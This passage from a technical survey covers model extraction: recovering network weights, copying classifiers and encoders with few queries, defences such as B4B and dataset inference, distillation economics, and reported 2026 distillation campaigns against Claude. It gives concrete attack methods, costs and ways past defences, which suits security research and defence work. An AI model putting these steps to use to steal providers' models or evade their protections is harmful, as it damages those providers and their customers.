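The figure of 2<sup>256</sup> was the running time of one algorithm. Suppose that in 2020 a provider had filled in the template for security claims with functional equivalence as the goal, a few million queries and t = 2<sup>200</sup> steps. The best published attack would have supported the claim for a network with several layers of 256 neurons. But the claim would have been false, because the neuron wiggle, which nobody had thought of yet, would have worked just as well in 2020.

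A lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. Examples are the counting bound and, if its cryptographic assumption holds, the hardness proof for networks built around a pseudorandom function. For ordinary trained networks, the best known attack gives providers only an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs.

The polynomial attacks work when the attacker can find bends for every neuron that matters and the resulting equations have a unique solution, so they do not contradict the proofs that some networks are hard to copy. In a 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues expected normally trained networks to meet these conditions, but accepted that someone could design a network to resist the attack.

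The security of AES also rests on the best known attack, but a running time of 2<sup>128</sup> for AES deserves more trust than one of 2<sup>256</sup> for a neural network. One reason is that cryptographers designed AES to resist chosen inputs and have spent decades trying to break it, while engineers design networks to be accurate. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted such attacks by accident.

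Ito and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the structure of ReLU networks is also a key reason why polynomial attacks are possible. A small enough change to the input leaves every neuron in the same state, so the network behaves like a linear function. In a good cipher, by contrast, changing a single input bit disturbs the nonlinear steps throughout the calculation. The network's local linearity lets an attacker isolate one neuron and turn a search over 2<sup>256</sup> combinations into 256 separate choices between two signs.

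Allowing a margin for faster computers would not have protected the provider. On computers a thousand times faster, the search would still take as long as about 2<sup>246</sup> steps at the old speed, while the new method needed only about 2<sup>51</sup> cycles. A provider who relies on the running time of the best known attack therefore has to judge how thoroughly researchers have looked for a better one. In 2020, they had only just begun to treat extraction as cryptanalysis.

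This uncertainty also affects secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols that let a customer use a model without revealing the input to the provider or the weights to the customer. The protocols protect the weights during the calculation, but they don't limit what the answers reveal. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that work on these protocols often assumes that the answers reveal little and that recovering the model from them is hard.

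The number of queries in a published attack, like its running time, is not a safe lower limit on what an attacker needs. For the smallest networks in the complete hard-label attack, with 13,546 parameters, the counting bound is about 130,000 queries if each parameter has 32 bits. The attack used 5.3 billion, about 40,000 times as many. Ito and colleagues suggest future work on collecting bends with fewer queries, and the counting bound allows for a large reduction.

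## Self-supervised learning and unlabelled data as substitutes for queries

The complete hard-label attack of 2026 needed at least 5.3 billion queries because the attacker wanted the victim's weights. An attacker who only wants a copy that does the task well needs far fewer, and can reduce the number further with unlabelled data and more computation. On one standard image dataset, published attacks reach roughly the same accuracy with between 250 and 10 million queries.

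"Self-supervised extraction" can refer to how the attacker trains the copy or to how the victim was trained. In the first case, the victim is an ordinary classifier and the attacker trains the copy with self-supervised learning, which makes a training signal out of unlabelled data. This saves queries because the attacker learns from data it never sends to the victim. In the second case, the victim is an encoder that its owner trained by self-supervised learning, and the attacker can train the copy by any method. This saves queries because each answer from the encoder contains so much information.

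### Learning from images without asking about them

Jagielski and colleagues tested two ways to learn from images that the attacker has not sent to the victim. The first is a rotation loss. The attacker rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the copy to predict the rotation. This requires no queries because the attacker already knows the right answer. To detect that a dog is upside down, the network has to learn something about what dogs look like, and it can use the same features to classify objects.

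For N images, the loss is

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=0}^{3}\ln p\big(j \mid R_j(x_i)\big),$$

where $R_j$ is the j-th rotation and p is the probability that the copy gives to the correct one. The attacker adds this to the usual loss on the images that the victim has labelled.

The victim in this test was the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker queried it on about 130,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million public photographs and used the rest only for the rotation task. Adding the rotation loss raised the copy's top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among its five best guesses) from 84.8% to 86.2%, but made almost no difference for a smaller network. Querying all 1.3 million photographs raised top-five accuracy to 94.3%, so the rotation loss recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by making fewer queries.

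The second method, MixMatch, worked much better. The copy predicts a label for each unlabelled image by averaging its predictions over several altered versions of the image and making the average more confident. It then trains on these labels, the victim's outputs, and blends of pairs of images. Strictly speaking, this is semi-supervised learning, since it starts from some labels.

Jagielski and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table shows the accuracy of the copies.

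| Queries | CIFAR-10, queried images only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | SVHN, queried images only | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 79.25% | 95.82% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 89.47% | 96.87% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 94.25% | 97.07% |
| Victim model | 95.75% | 95.75% | 97.36% | 97.36% |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better copy than 4,000 without it. This took more computation, since the attacker had to train the copy on tens of thousands of images instead of 250. The counting bound still holds, because it concerns exact copies. Images of the same kind resemble one another, so the copy can learn much of the grouping from unlabelled images, and the attacker needs the victim's answers, 25 per class on average, mainly to name the groups.

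The attacker in the experiment had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images used to train the victim, without the labels. Few real attackers would have the victim's own training images, so the 250-query figure shows how few queries an attacker can need when the unlabelled data are ideal.

### Borrowing from public models

An attacker without such data can use pre-trained models. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, ran 180 versions of an attack against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels. With 1,000 queries to one of them, a copy that started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached 82% accuracy. A smaller network that started from random weights reached 50% with the same number of queries, and needed between 10,000 and 20,000 to pass 82%. Part of the gap comes from the difference in architecture, but the attacker also benefited from the computation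 others had already done to train the ImageNet weights.

Attackers can also get training images from public image generators. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompted a generator with "a photo of a" followed by each class name and trained a copy on the results. Before any queries to the victim, the copy classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In the hard-label tests, a copy reached 81.5% accuracy with 5,000 queries and 87.9% with 200,000, compared with about 94% for the victim.

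Most of that accuracy came from the generator, which could already produce images of cats and trucks from the class names alone. The victim contributed more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, the copy's accuracy was 45.5% before any queries and 60.5% after 150,000, compared with 79.9% for the victim. A generator would presumably help less if the attacker wanted knowledge that no public model has.

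### Replacing data with queries

Queries can also substitute for data. In data-free extraction, an attacker who has no suitable images makes up for it with a very large query budget. The attacker trains a generator to turn random noise into images on which the copy's outputs differ from the victim's, and trains the copy to match the victim's outputs on those images.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the victim's scores change when an image changes slightly. Two early attacks, MAZE and DFME, estimated this by sending the victim slightly altered images, which is one reason they took about 20 million queries each. Sanyal and colleagues used the changes in the copy's scores in place of the victim's, because the attacker can inspect the copy freely and calculate them directly. Their attack took 8 million hard-label queries.

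*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) gives the attacker no public images and only hard labels. The attack trains two copies of the victim and uses a generator to find images on which the copies disagree. At least one copy must differ from the victim on each of these images, and the attacker can find them without querying the victim. The attack also stores up to a million old answers and trains on them again, which requires no new queries.

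With 10 million queries, the new attack reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.6% and 77.3% for the victim models. The best earlier method reached 81.8% and 50.2% with the same budget. DFME reached only 59.1% and 24.3% with 30 million queries, although it had access to the victim's scores. The CIFAR-10 attack took 4.4 hours, so an attacker who could send queries fast enough would not need unusual computing power.

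An attacker without real images also has trouble judging the copy. In one run of the earlier method, the copy's accuracy was 51% after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million, but the attacker had no test images to reveal the difference. Nguyen and colleagues reduced such swings in accuracy by making the generator's output change less from round to round. Oliynyk and colleagues found a related problem with images from a public generator. A copy that scored 95% on held-out artificial images scored only 77% on real ones.

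The next table compares four of these attacks on CIFAR-10. The victims' accuracies ranged from 93.9% to 95.8%, and the networks and interfaces differed, so the comparison is rough.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No images | 10,000,000 | 85.2% |
| Images from a public generator | 5,000 | 81.5% |
| 4,000 of the victim's training images | 4,000 | 86.5% |
| All the victim's training images, without labels | 250 | 88.0% |

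The first attack uses 40,000 times as many queries as the last and produces a slightly worse copy. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the first would cost $1,000 and the last 2.5 cents. Nguyen and colleagues found that 2 million queries already give a decent copy, and suggest that providers could use this finding to set rate limits. A limit just below 2 million would hinder an attacker with no images, but it would be hundreds of times higher than the other three attacks need.

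### A ceiling on fidelity

Extra data and computation help an attacker learn the task, but they help much less with reproducing the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues copied their clothing classifier, which was right about 90% of the time, with 93.4% fidelity. The attacker in that experiment already had the victim's exact training set and knew how the victim had been trained.

Fidelity rose only to 93.7% when the attacker also had the victim's random starting weights and the order of its training data. The only remaining difference was small variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. Even with this information, the two models agreed on only 73.6% of images altered to fool the victim.

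Training involves many arbitrary choices, which can affect how a model labels an image halfway between a shirt and a coat. More computing power does not reveal how these choices affected the victim model's labels. An attacker could train a thousand copies on the same answers from the victim and find the images on which the copies disagree, but would still have to query the victim on those images to learn which copies were right.

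The 93% figure is not a universal limit, since Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8% fidelity against a victim with 97.1% accuracy. They argue that the victim's accuracy limits fidelity, because copies learn its correct answers far better than its errors. In one case, a copy reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% of its wrong ones. This tendency has exceptions. One of their own copies agreed with its victim on 91.95% of images although the victim was right on only 91.76%, and the clothing copies above also exceeded their victim's accuracy.

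The limit on how closely a copy can match its victim matters little to a thief who wants an accurate model. One of Oliynyk and colleagues' copies, which started from pre-trained weights, classified 96.7% of test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for its victim. The limit does matter to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants a copy that makes the victim's errors. But it applies only to copies trained on examples, so a provider cannot rely on it if an attacker can solve for the network's weights instead.

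### When the victim is an encoder

Companies sell access to encoders because customers can build many different products on the same vectors. Owners often train encoders with contrastive learning. They make two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the encoder to give the two versions similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. This requires no labels, so the owner can use enormous datasets.

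Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, compared several ways to steal such encoders. The simplest, direct extraction, did as well as or better than the more elaborate ones in most tests:

1. Choose a batch of images and, if desired, alter them.
2. Send them to the victim and record the vectors it returns.
3. Run the images through the copy.
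4. Measure how far the copy's vectors are from the victim's, using a loss function.
5. Adjust the copy's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with the next batch.

The choice of loss affects the result considerably. Mean squared error compares the two vectors for each image number by number. InfoNCE also uses the other images in the batch. If the copy gives image i the vector $a_i$ and the victim gives it $v_i$, a simple form of the loss is

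$$-\ln\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalises similarity to the wrong vectors. If τ = 0.5 and the copy's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the right vector and 0.1 and 0.2 to two others, the fraction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The attacker can reduce the loss by moving the copy's vector closer to the right one or further from the others. A third loss, soft nearest neighbours, also compares vectors this way. *Can't Steal?* (2022) likewise recommends a contrastive loss for stealing encoders, because treating each image separately ignores how the vectors relate to one another.

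Dziedzic and colleagues judged each copy by training a simple linear classifier on its vectors. They copied an encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 9,000 queries and the soft nearest neighbours loss. The classifier reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the copy and 79.0% with the victim. The query images came from CIFAR-10's test set, so results on other tasks are more reliable evidence. On STL10, another set of photographs, the copy scored 67.1% and the victim 67.9%. On house numbers, the copy did slightly better than the victim.

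A larger encoder, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to copy. The table gives the results with the InfoNCE loss.

| Task | Victim | Copy, 50,000 queries | Copy, 200,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 90.3% | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 35.1% | 53.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 79.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

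How well a stolen encoder works depends heavily on the task the attacker plans to use it for. The attack looks most complete on the clothing task. On the hundred-class task, the copy was still 18 points behind the original after 200,000 queries, and on house numbers it got worse with more queries before recovering to 71.5% at 250,000.

### How much a vector reveals

The larger encoder returns 2,048 numbers per query. At 32 bits each, they can carry up to 65,536 bits of information, about 6,600 times the maximum of 9.97 bits for a hard label from 1,000 classes.

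The advantage of stealing through vectors rather than labels is smaller in practice. When Dziedzic and colleagues stole the same CIFAR-10 encoder through its vectors, the copy supported 75.5% accuracy, compared with 66.9% when they put a classifier on top of the encoder and stole it through labels. The gap was much wider on house numbers, at 69.6% against 38.1%, probably because labels for animals and vehicles reveal little about digits.

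An attacker can also do without much of the fine detail in the 65,536 bits. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) rounded every number in a 512-number vector to one decimal place. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, this cuts the maximum from 16,384 bits to about 1,770. For three encoders, accuracy on tasks using the stolen copies changed by less than 2.5 points, while paying customers who used the rounded vectors lost between 7 and 10 points of accuracy.

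### One answer for many images

Liu and colleagues also found a way to use each answer more than once. A contrastive encoder should give nearly the same vector to a photograph and to a flipped or recoloured version of it. The attacker can therefore query the original once and treat the answer as the victim's answer to every altered version. If v is the victim, a the copy and $\tilde{x}$ an altered version of image x, the attacker minimises

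$$d\big(v(x), a(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(v(x), a(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where d is the distance between two vectors and λ sets the weight of the second term. The attacker makes a new $\tilde{x}$ in each pass over the data, but never sends it to the victim.

In one test, the attacker had 2,500 images and trained for 100 passes. Querying each image and all its altered versions would have taken 2,500 × 101 = 252,500 queries. The researchers compared four approaches by how well a traffic-sign classifier performed when built on the resulting encoder. The victim scored 80.7% on this task.

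| Approach | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train an encoder on the 2,500 images alone | 0 | 71.4% |
| Match the victim on the original images only | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Query the altered images too | 252,500 | 79.1% |
| Reuse each answer | 2,500 | 79.2% |

Reusing answers cut the number of queries by 99% without reducing accuracy. The attacker could reach 71.4% accuracy without the victim, so stealing added about eight points.

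The attack also worked on Clarifai's commercial encoder, whose architecture and training data the attackers did not know. They sent 5,000 queries, which cost $16 at $3.20 per thousand. On four tasks, classifiers built on the copy reached at least 95% of the accuracy of those built on the original. Liu and colleagues contrast the $16 with the $931.60 they paid to send all 291,128 training and test images for these tasks through Clarifai's service once. The larger sum is what a customer would pay to use the encoder and does not measure what Clarifai spent to train it.

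OpenAI's image encoder CLIP is a better comparison for training resources. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours (255,744 processor-hours). Training the copy took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one processor of a different type, and the copy achieved at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy on each of the four tasks.

*Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) disputes the assumption behind the method. It argues that the vectors for an image and its altered versions are only modestly similar when the attacker's images differ from the victim's training images, and can even lie closer to the vectors of other images than to each other. It proposes giving each image a single reference vector, or prototype, that stays fixed throughout training. With either method, the attacker queries the victim before training and can then train for as long as they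 like.

### Commercial text encoders

Search engines and chatbots use text encoders to find passages relevant to a question. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two encoders, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Cohere. They collected vectors for about 8.7 million questions and web passages, for an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They then used a single graphics processor to train BERT, a public language model with up to 340 million parameters, to produce vectors pointing in the same direction. They estimated that replicating the models' effectiveness cost under $300.

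On 17 search tasks from outside the training data, OpenAI's encoder averaged 52.5 out of 100 for ranking the top ten results, and its copy averaged 46.7. Cohere's encoder averaged 52.8 and its copy 47.1. The Cohere copy's score rose to 51.9 when it encoded only the questions and searched passages that Cohere's own encoder had processed, which shows that the copy's vectors were close enough to the originals to be used alongside them.

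This attack used over a thousand times as many queries as the one on Clarifai, but each query cost about a thousandth of a cent. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) cites the result as evidence that API access can be enough to reproduce most of a commercial encoder's search performance. A copied encoder can serve as a product, but it can also help with further attacks. The same paper describes an attack that trains a stand-in for the victim encoder on a small leaked set of texts and vectors, then uses it to reconstruct other texts from their vectors.

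### Defending an encoder

Dziedzic and colleagues examined five defences that researchers had designed for classifiers and judged all of them inadequate for encoders in their existing form.

| Defence | Difficulty with encoders |
|---|---|
| Watermarking, which plants a secret behaviour that copies inherit | Usual versions rely on labels, and a replacement using rotated images requires retraining the encoder |
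| Changing the answers slightly | Random noise also harms customers, and more targeted changes require knowing what each customer will use the vectors for |
| Detecting suspicious queries | Customers send a very wide range of inputs, and an attacker can send ordinary photographs |
| Dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model shows traces of the victim's training data | It measures distances to the boundaries between classes, which encoders do not have |
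| Proof of work, which sets harder puzzles for suspicious users | It judges suspicion from class probabilities, which encoders do not return |

Later in 2022, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues solved some of these problems in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, which adapted dataset inference by modelling the statistical distribution of an encoder's vectors. In a stolen encoder, the vectors for the victim's training images are more typical of that distribution than those for other images of the same kind. This difference does not appear in an independently trained encoder. The test identified stolen encoders on five image datasets, but it requires an arbitrator with access to the suspect encoder and can only detect theft after it has happened.

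Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, tried to stop the theft while it is under way. They observed that a customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, receives vectors from a small part of the space of possible vectors, while an attacker copying the whole encoder needs vectors from most of it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions and tracks the share c that each user's answers have reached. It then adds random noise to the answers, with a standard deviation that grows with c. With the settings in the main experiments, this is

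$$\sigma = 10^{-6}\left(10^{7.5c}-1\right).$$

A customer who has reached 30% of the regions gets noise of about 0.0002, which is harmless. At 76%, the noise is about 0.5, enough to reduce a classifier built on the vectors to chance accuracy. B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently to stop attackers from spreading their queries over several accounts. To learn how to convert one account's vectors into another's, an attacker has to send some of the same images from both.

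The main experiments defended an encoder trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracy that the vectors supported on CIFAR-10.

| User | Queries | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The whole task | None | 90.4% |
| Customer | The whole task | B4B | 90.2% |
| Attacker, one account | 50,000 | None | 65.2% |
| Attacker, one account | 50,000 | B4B | 35.7% |
| Attacker, one account | 100,000 | None | 68.1% |
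| Attacker, one account | 100,000 | B4B | 12.0% |
| Attacker, two accounts | 100,000 in all | B4B | 39.6% |
| Attacker, six accounts | About 100,000 in all | B4B | 26.6% |

With the defence on, an attacker with one account did worse by sending more queries. Extra accounts helped only a little, because the attacker had to use 10,000 queries per account on the conversion. An attacker with ten accounts of 10,000 queries each would have no queries left to train the copy.

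These results concern particular attackers, and there is no proof that B4B would stop others. *BESA (2025)*, for example, is designed to attack encoders whose owners perturb the vectors. B4B also depends on customers having narrow interests. It could flag a customer who indexes photographs from all over the web, and it would miss an attacker who wants to copy the encoder for only one kind of image.

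Attacks that need few queries are also hard for B4B to stop. An attacker who sends 2,500 images can reach at most 2,500 of the 4,096 regions, or 61%. The formula then gives noise of no more than 0.04, and Dubiński and colleagues found that even noise of 0.1 lowered attackers' results by less than one point. The 2,500-query version of StolenEncoder would therefore probably get past B4B at these settings. But that attack succeeded against a small encoder, and a copy of the ImageNet encoder made with so few queries might be poor. The provider could make the noise grow sooner, but customers with varied data would then lose accuracy too.

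## Whether an attacker with large computing power has reason to extract

Papers on extraction tend to assume that the attacker has little unlabelled data or computing power, although an attacker with plenty of both could use them to replace most queries and so ought to be especially dangerous. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence that falsifies answers to suspicious queries, gives the usual reason: an attacker with enough unlabelled data and computing power "can train the model independently".

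If this is right, a provider can ignore attackers with a large compute budget t, because they have no motive. The argument needs four premises:

- The attacker wants only a model that does the same task.
- Computing power is what the attacker lacks.
- The victim model offers nothing that computing power cannot buy.
- Queries cost so much that independent training is the better deal.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument concerns only attackers' motives. If a provider misjudges those motives, assuming a small t gives no protection, because more computing power never makes an attacker less able to extract. The argument also leaves out the fact that an attacker with unlabelled scans and computing power still needs a source of labels to learn which scans show a tumour.

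The first premise fails for an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the victim model. A model trained independently makes its own mistakes. Two spam filters that each classify 90% of emails correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them, and those are the emails a spammer cares about. The other premises matter for an attacker who wants to steal the model.

### How much a thief saves

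*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) offers the best support for the independent-training argument. They set out to distinguish between what an attacker learns from the victim model and what the attacker's own data already provide, and concluded that the attacker often pays about as much for a model as the victim's owner did.

Their baseline attacker had a random part of the victim's training data, queried the victim with only those items, and trained a copy on the full scores it returned. They ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

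| Share of the victim's training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Other attackers supplemented this data with random images, photographs from unrelated datasets, nonsense text or sentences from Wikipedia, until they had made as many queries as the training set had items. Another used 20 million synthetic images. The extra queries helped attackers who had little relevant data. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data improved by up to 50%, but one with half of it improved by at most 1.4%.

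Shafran and colleagues then compared copies trained on the victim's full scores, on its top answers alone and on the true labels. The copies were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. An attacker with the right kind of data was therefore using the victim as a labelling service, and could have used another one instead.

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Amazon would cost $2,400, at four cents each. An attack with 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At the price of $0.0001 that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, the queries would cost $2,000, and the attacker would still have to pay for the computing. An attacker who has 3,000 of the real images and queries each once would break even at 80 cents per query. This comparison favours the attacker, since even 10% of the training data gave a copy with only 79% accuracy.

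The 250-query attack on CIFAR-10 fits this account well. The attacker had all the training images without labels, and could have bought 250 labels from Amazon for $10 without querying the victim model.

In a further test, Shafran and colleagues altered the victim so that it gave false but consistent answers to inputs unlike its training data. The extra queries then helped much less, and sometimes left the copy worse than the baseline. Attackers without suitable data had been relying on the victim to behave informatively on irrelevant inputs. (The change mattered less for some of the text attacks, where the substitute sentences resembled the real ones.)

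These results are convincing for a classifier of cats and trucks, whose labels almost anyone can supply. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception. Language models are a much larger one, because an answer may be a working program or a long chain of reasoning that would take a person hours to write. A service that supplies such answers as labels is very valuable even to someone with excellent data. The cost comparison also covers only data and labels, not training, so it cannot show whether the motive to extract disappears as t grows.

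### When a teacher beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how the value of a teacher language model changes with the student's computing budget. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model better predicts the next token of real text.

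For ordinary training, the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens follows

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. A student with N<sub>S</sub> parameters that learns from D<sub>S</sub> tokens follows a different formula:

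$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

Here L<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's loss, and g is a positive factor that depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have reached by ordinary training. As the student grows and sees more tokens, the bracket shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A model in ordinary training can keep improving until its loss reaches E.

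Distillation was the better choice only if the student's computing budget or number of tokens was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had another use. If a developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total computation.

An extraction attack always meets the condition about the teacher, because somebody else has already paid for the teacher. The threshold makes the independent-training argument precise. For a student of fixed size, enough computing power makes the teacher useless. But attackers with more computing power usually train larger models, for which the threshold is higher. A budget that makes the teacher useless for a student with one billion parameters may leave it valuable for one with 100 billion.

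The division of the computing bill shows why the teacher is attractive. Using the common approximation that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token and 6N to learn from it, the total is

$$6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,$$

where the three terms cover the student's training, the teacher's answers and the teacher's own training on D<sub>T</sub> tokens. Suppose the student has 10 billion parameters and learns from 200 billion tokens, while the teacher has a trillion parameters and learned from 20 trillion.

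| Work | Operations | Who does it in an extraction attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Attacker |
| Producing the teacher's answers | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Provider |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Provider |

The provider does 33 times as much work as the attacker to answer the queries, and had already done 10,000 times as much to train the model. The attacker therefore gets computing power, among other things, from the victim. Even a company with large data centres can have reason to want this, because it rarely has more computing power than it can use.

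The thresholds that Busbridge and colleagues found do not directly apply to extraction through an API. Their students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while most commercial services return only text. The researchers also measured loss on English web pages, not the ability to reason or write software. They observed a "capacity gap", in which a better teacher eventually produced a worse student because the student could no longer imitate it, so an attacker cannot assume that the strongest model on the market is the best one to copy.

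### The campaigns reported in 2026

According to their American competitors and the US government, companies that can train their own large language models have been extracting other companies' models on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a reply, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies reportedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account query limit is a poor guide to q.

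In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total from May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

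The last column of the table converts exchanges into tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Nathan Lambert, who researches open language models, gave that range in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response in Interconnects to the February disclosure.

| Company | Period | Exchanges, at least | Tokens under the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
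| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
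| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |

Most of the activity in the February report involved coding, using software tools and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide the reward signal for training its own model by trial and error. In the later campaign, Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning and used it to fine-tune its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

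Some of the other uses hardly resemble copying. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Zhipu spent most of its exchanges on cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi fed its users' recorded sessions to Claude to turn them into better training data. In all these cases the victim's model does work that the attacker might want done even if they could eventually train an equally good model.

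Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement, and listed purposes ranging from legal work and creative writing to mathematics and software engineering.

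That advisory says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data taken between late 2024 and mid-2025 from several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those two models came out after mid-2025, and after the original R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, which was published before most of the listed models existed.

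Chinese officials and commentators reject the accusations. The Chinese embassy dismissed an earlier White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation is standard across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". In the quoted remarks, Tian defended the technique but did not dispute the number of exchanges. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer of recorded conversations with Claude.

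### How these numbers compare with research

The four attacks in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* used at most 10,000 queries each. Alibaba's reported total is about 15,000 times as large. It is also 17 times the number of texts that Tamber and colleagues used to copy commercial encoders, and 15 times the 10 million queries in the data-free attack on CIFAR-10. But Ito and colleagues needed 5.3 billion queries, 35 times Alibaba's total, to recover the weights of a network with about 14,000 parameters. Experiments on copying behaviour therefore use far fewer queries than real attackers have used, while attacks on weights still need more.

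A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. If Claude wrote 10,000 tokens in each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the replies could carry up to 25 trillion bits, which is more than the 16 trillion bits in a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The counting bound would then no longer rule out an exact copy of such a model. But real text is predictable, so it carries only a small fraction of the maximum, and nobody knows how to compute the weights from it.

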